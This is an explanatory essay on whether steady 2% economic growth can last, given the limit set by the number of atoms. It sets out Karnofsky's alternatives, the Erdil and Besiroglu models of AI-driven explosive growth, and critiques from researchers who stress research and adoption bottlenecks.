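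All this requires an endless supply of products unlike the old ones, which Hanson doubted in *Limits to Art*. In Horii's model, measured growth falls to zero if new goods are close substitutes for old ones and people never lose interest in the old ones. People also have limited time and attention, which Trammell's formula leaves out.

If people do lose interest, measured growth can continue without making anyone better off. Horii's extreme case resembles a cycle of fashions, in which consumers value goods only for being new. Measured output grows at a steady rate for ever, while utility stays constant. Neither Hanson's dice nor Karnofsky's perfect year rules out this kind of growth, but it is not the kind Caplan hoped for.

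## From the end of steady growth to the debate over AI

Hanson used the atoms argument to forecast a return to subsistence incomes. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, used it to argue that if growth at today's rate cannot last, people alive now are living through a very unusual period and should be ready for it to end, perhaps abruptly.

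### Karnofsky's three alternatives

The world economy has grown faster than the 2% a year that *This Can't Go On* uses, partly because poorer countries can adopt technology that richer ones already have. Karnofsky wanted the growth rate of the richest economies. He checked his guess against American growth, which was 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020 and 2.05% from 2015 to 2020.

After 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, world output would be about 3 × 10^70 times its current size. Karnofsky's high estimate is that the galaxy has 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. He could imagine this, but only after changes far greater than any in human history, and he thought people were more likely to run out of discoveries and resources first.

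Growth this fast is also recent. According to 80,000 Hours, a podcast that interviewed Karnofsky about his essays, the world economy grew less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history. Growth looks steady on a chart that starts in 1950, but on one that starts in 5000 BC the line turns almost vertical near the end.

Karnofsky described three alternatives to steady growth. Growth could slow to zero and stay there (stagnation), or it could speed up enormously until it reached physical limits (explosion). Or a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could damage civilization so badly that growth never regained today's rate (collapse). He allowed for other outcomes too.

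He also concluded that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. A century of 2% growth multiplies output about sevenfold, and his calculation allows about 82 such centuries, consecutive or not. There could be more only if the economy repeatedly shrank and grew back. His conclusion assumes that growth stays near 2% for the rest of this century.

The philosopher William MacAskill adopted the argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about the moral importance of future generations. Its endnotes credit Karnofsky and, through him, Hanson. In Astral Codex Ten's review of the book, ten thousand years of 2% growth increase wealth 10^86-fold, but there are only 10^67 atoms to support it. Each atom would have to support 10^19 of today's world economies. This is far more than Karnofsky's six, because 1,800 more years of growth multiply output by another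 3 × 10^15 and because 10^67 is roughly the number of atoms within ten thousand light-years, rather than in the whole galaxy.

MacAskill says the era of fast growth began about 250 years ago and will end when growth falls below 1% a year. He thinks values are still easy to change during this era and may persist for a very long time afterward. He considers the period enormously influential but does not claim it is the most influential ever.

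MacAskill also worries that growth could stagnate much sooner, for reasons unrelated to the number of atoms. As Schliesser points out, this worry rests on evidence that research is getting harder and that birth rates fall as countries become richer. Schliesser quotes the economist Charles Jones, whose work MacAskill relies on, as saying that his results are not a forecast and that AI might keep living standards rising even if the population shrinks.

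### Which alternative, and when

If the atoms argument's premises hold, 2% growth cannot continue for another ten thousand years. The argument gives no reason to expect stagnation rather than explosion or collapse, and very little indication of when growth at this rate will end. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in the next hundred years would be about 1.2%, split among all the alternatives.

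Nothing supports an even spread, and other assumptions give very different answers. One rule of thumb is to assume that we are equally likely to be observing an era at any point in its life. An era that has already lasted 250 years then has a 100 in 350 chance, or 29%, of ending within the next hundred. The difference between 1.2% and 29% comes entirely from assumptions that people add to the atoms argument.

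Writers who accept the same arithmetic have made opposite forecasts. In his essay on near-zero growth for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Magnus Vinding quotes Hanson's calculation and concludes that growth must fall almost to zero fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. He suspects that growth may already have peaked. World output grew about 6% in 1965 and has since doubled three times, yet its growth rate has fallen by about half. Earlier in history, apart from brief fluctuations, three doublings had always brought faster growth.

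In 2017 Vinding concluded only that nobody should be more than 90% sure of faster growth in the future. In the 2022 version of the essay, he tentatively expected that growth well above today's rate would not last. His reading of the trend is reasonable, but it rests on a few decades of data. It does not use Hanson's argument about atoms.

Hanson expected growth to accelerate greatly before it ended. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a fairly regular pace, separated by abrupt jumps to a faster pace. In a passage Vinding quotes, Hanson calculated that if the next jump resembled earlier ones, it would come within about seventy years and the economy would then double every seven to sixteen days. At that pace, the growth that takes 8,200 years in Karnofsky's example would take four and a half to ten years. Hanson now expects several centuries of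 decline first.

Some of Karnofsky's readers asked why a limit thousands of years away should matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he gave two reasons. The first was that far more people will probably live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so it is worth looking for things people can do today that would affect them, such as reducing the risk of extinction. The second was that people dismiss strange forecasts too easily because they assume the way things have been for generations is normal and stable.

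The second reason bears more directly on the growth debate. Someone who knows that fast growth is recent and temporary has less reason to assume by default that it will continue. But a temporary era may still last for thousands of years. Karnofsky seems to have accepted this, since he described his conclusions as resting on "pretty basic observations, not detailed reasoning about AI" and made the case about AI separately.

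### The case for an explosion

Part of the case comes from history. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to past world output and extended it. The curve reaches infinite output this century, which Karnofsky interprets as growth going as fast as it can until it reaches physical limits.

A curve can reach infinity in a finite time if growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Suppose the economy takes 35 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. The next takes 17.5 years, then 8.75, and so on, so an endless series of doublings fits into 70 years. No real economy could complete the series, for the reasons Hanson gave, but those limits might take effect only after a great deal of growth.

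Vinding objects that Roodman's model fits recent history badly. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he notes that nearly all the growth rates from 1600 to 1970 were towards the top of the range the model implies, while those since 1980 have been towards the bottom and have generally moved lower. This is good evidence that something changed. Vinding's other evidence includes slowing progress in science and computer hardware. He also thought, wrongly, that the growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs stopped after 2018.

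Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain the slowdown in a way that leaves room for another acceleration. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed in richer countries, and this feedback weakened. Investors can't turn profits directly into more workers, but they can buy more computers. If AI could do nearly all the work people do, including research, the feedback would return.

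Their simplest model makes output equal to

Y = A × K^β

Here A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises when only the number of machines increases. Both technology and machines grow through investment, and growth accelerates if β plus the return to research is greater than 1. An estimate from American data puts the return to research at 0.32, which already allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates if β is greater than 0.68, meaning that doubling the machines raises output by more than about 60%. If an economy with twice as much of everything produces twice as much, β is 1, well above the threshold.

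Another of their models assumes no technological progress. Growth still exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of income that people save and invest. Using the computing prices of the time and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20% would be enough. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they estimated, people would have to save their entire income, which makes explosive growth unrealistic. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about eight years. The $15,000 estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which physical work would require.

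Hanson had reached a similar result in 2001. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, once machines could do most jobs in his model, growth rose from 4.3% a year to around 40%, about the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI that can do most or all human work arrives. They reached this judgment by weighing the models against nine objections, and warned that it applies the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

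### How long explosive growth could last

Physical limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that people use around 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun, and that the economy has room to grow 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. At 30% a year, that would take 26 to 35 years if output per unit of energy did not improve. The energy timelines of Nachtrieb and Smith are consistent with this.

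Land may be a tighter constraint. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the economy needed built-up land in proportion to its output, 30% annual growth would use all of it in about 16 years. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it unlikely that shortages of land, energy or machinery would block explosive growth, though they took the possibility seriously. The nearest precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest.

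The table shows how long growth at various rates would take to reach three levels. It assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, and the last column excludes the time needed to cross the galaxy.

| Growth of world output | All the sunlight reaching the Earth | One world economy per atom in the solar system | One world economy per atom in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 350–465 years | 6,600 years | 8,100 years |
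| 30% a year | 26–35 years | 500 years | 610 years |
| Doubling every year | 10–13 years | 190 years | 230 years |
| Doubling every month | 10–13 months | 16 years | 19 years |

Karnofsky rounded the last two figures in the right-hand column up to 250 and 20 years and treated them as maximums. Even as maximums they are generous, because faster growth leaves less time to reach the rest of the galaxy's atoms. A civilization that doubled its output every month could travel no more than 20 light-years in 20 years, so it would have only the atoms of the solar system and a few nearby stars.

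An explosion would therefore be brief by historical standards, but even its first two decades, at 30% growth a year, would multiply world output by 190. Nearly all the practical consequences would come long before the supply of atoms limited growth.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

The main objections to the idea of explosive growth concern research, consumers and institutions. A reader of Econlib (2010) raised one of them against Hanson, that there is a limit to how fast human society can build and adapt to new technology.

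The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a direct reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, focuses on the return to research. American research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country must keep doubling its research effort to maintain the same growth. According to the paper, the return of 0.32 is likely to drift towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If it reached zero, growth would accelerate only if doubling the machines more than doubled output.

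This is probably the most important disagreement about the models. Doubling research effort every 13 years means increasing it by about 5.5% a year, which is difficult with people but might be easy with AI. But the estimate of 0.32 comes from an economy where research grew slowly, and nobody knows whether it would hold if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold in a few decades.

The reply also argues that people would remain the final consumers. They have only 24 hours a day, and as automated goods become cheap they spend more of their income on things that still need human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu had estimated that if people insisted on human labour for 5% to 10% of what they buy, output could still rise 3,000- to 36,000-fold, under their preferred assumption about how readily people substitute one good for another. With a share of 25% and much less substitution, output could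 rise only eightfold, which would count as explosive growth if it happened within about eight years.

These calculations treat automated goods as unlimited, so they overstate the gains somewhat. They still suggest that a preference for human service would not prevent a large increase in output, though it could prevent a long period of explosive growth. In its reply, the Foundation accepts that AI could speed up growth dramatically for a time, but doubts that growth would ever stay at 30% a year.

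More recent criticism has focused on how slowly organizations change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies while remaining under human control. They expected adoption to lag decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

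In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to know whether simulated testing and better regulation could shorten them.

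They also doubt that AI is close to automating research, the step that the feedback in the growth models depends on. AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence about the systems tested in 2026, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

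Growth figures cannot yet settle whether AI will cause explosive growth. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, a tenth of the rate that would count as explosive. But if the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest of the economy, most of the gains from automation come when the last of those tasks are automated. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simulations, automating tasks at a constant pace produces slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end. The economy could therefore look much as it does today for a long time, whether or not it is headed for explosive growth.

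Bottlenecks might also slow the change without stopping it. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a ten-thousandfold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years, which is about 12% growth a year and well short of their definition of explosive. If growth somehow continued at that rate, in about 1,400 years the economy would be as large as today's world economy multiplied by the number of atoms in the galaxy.
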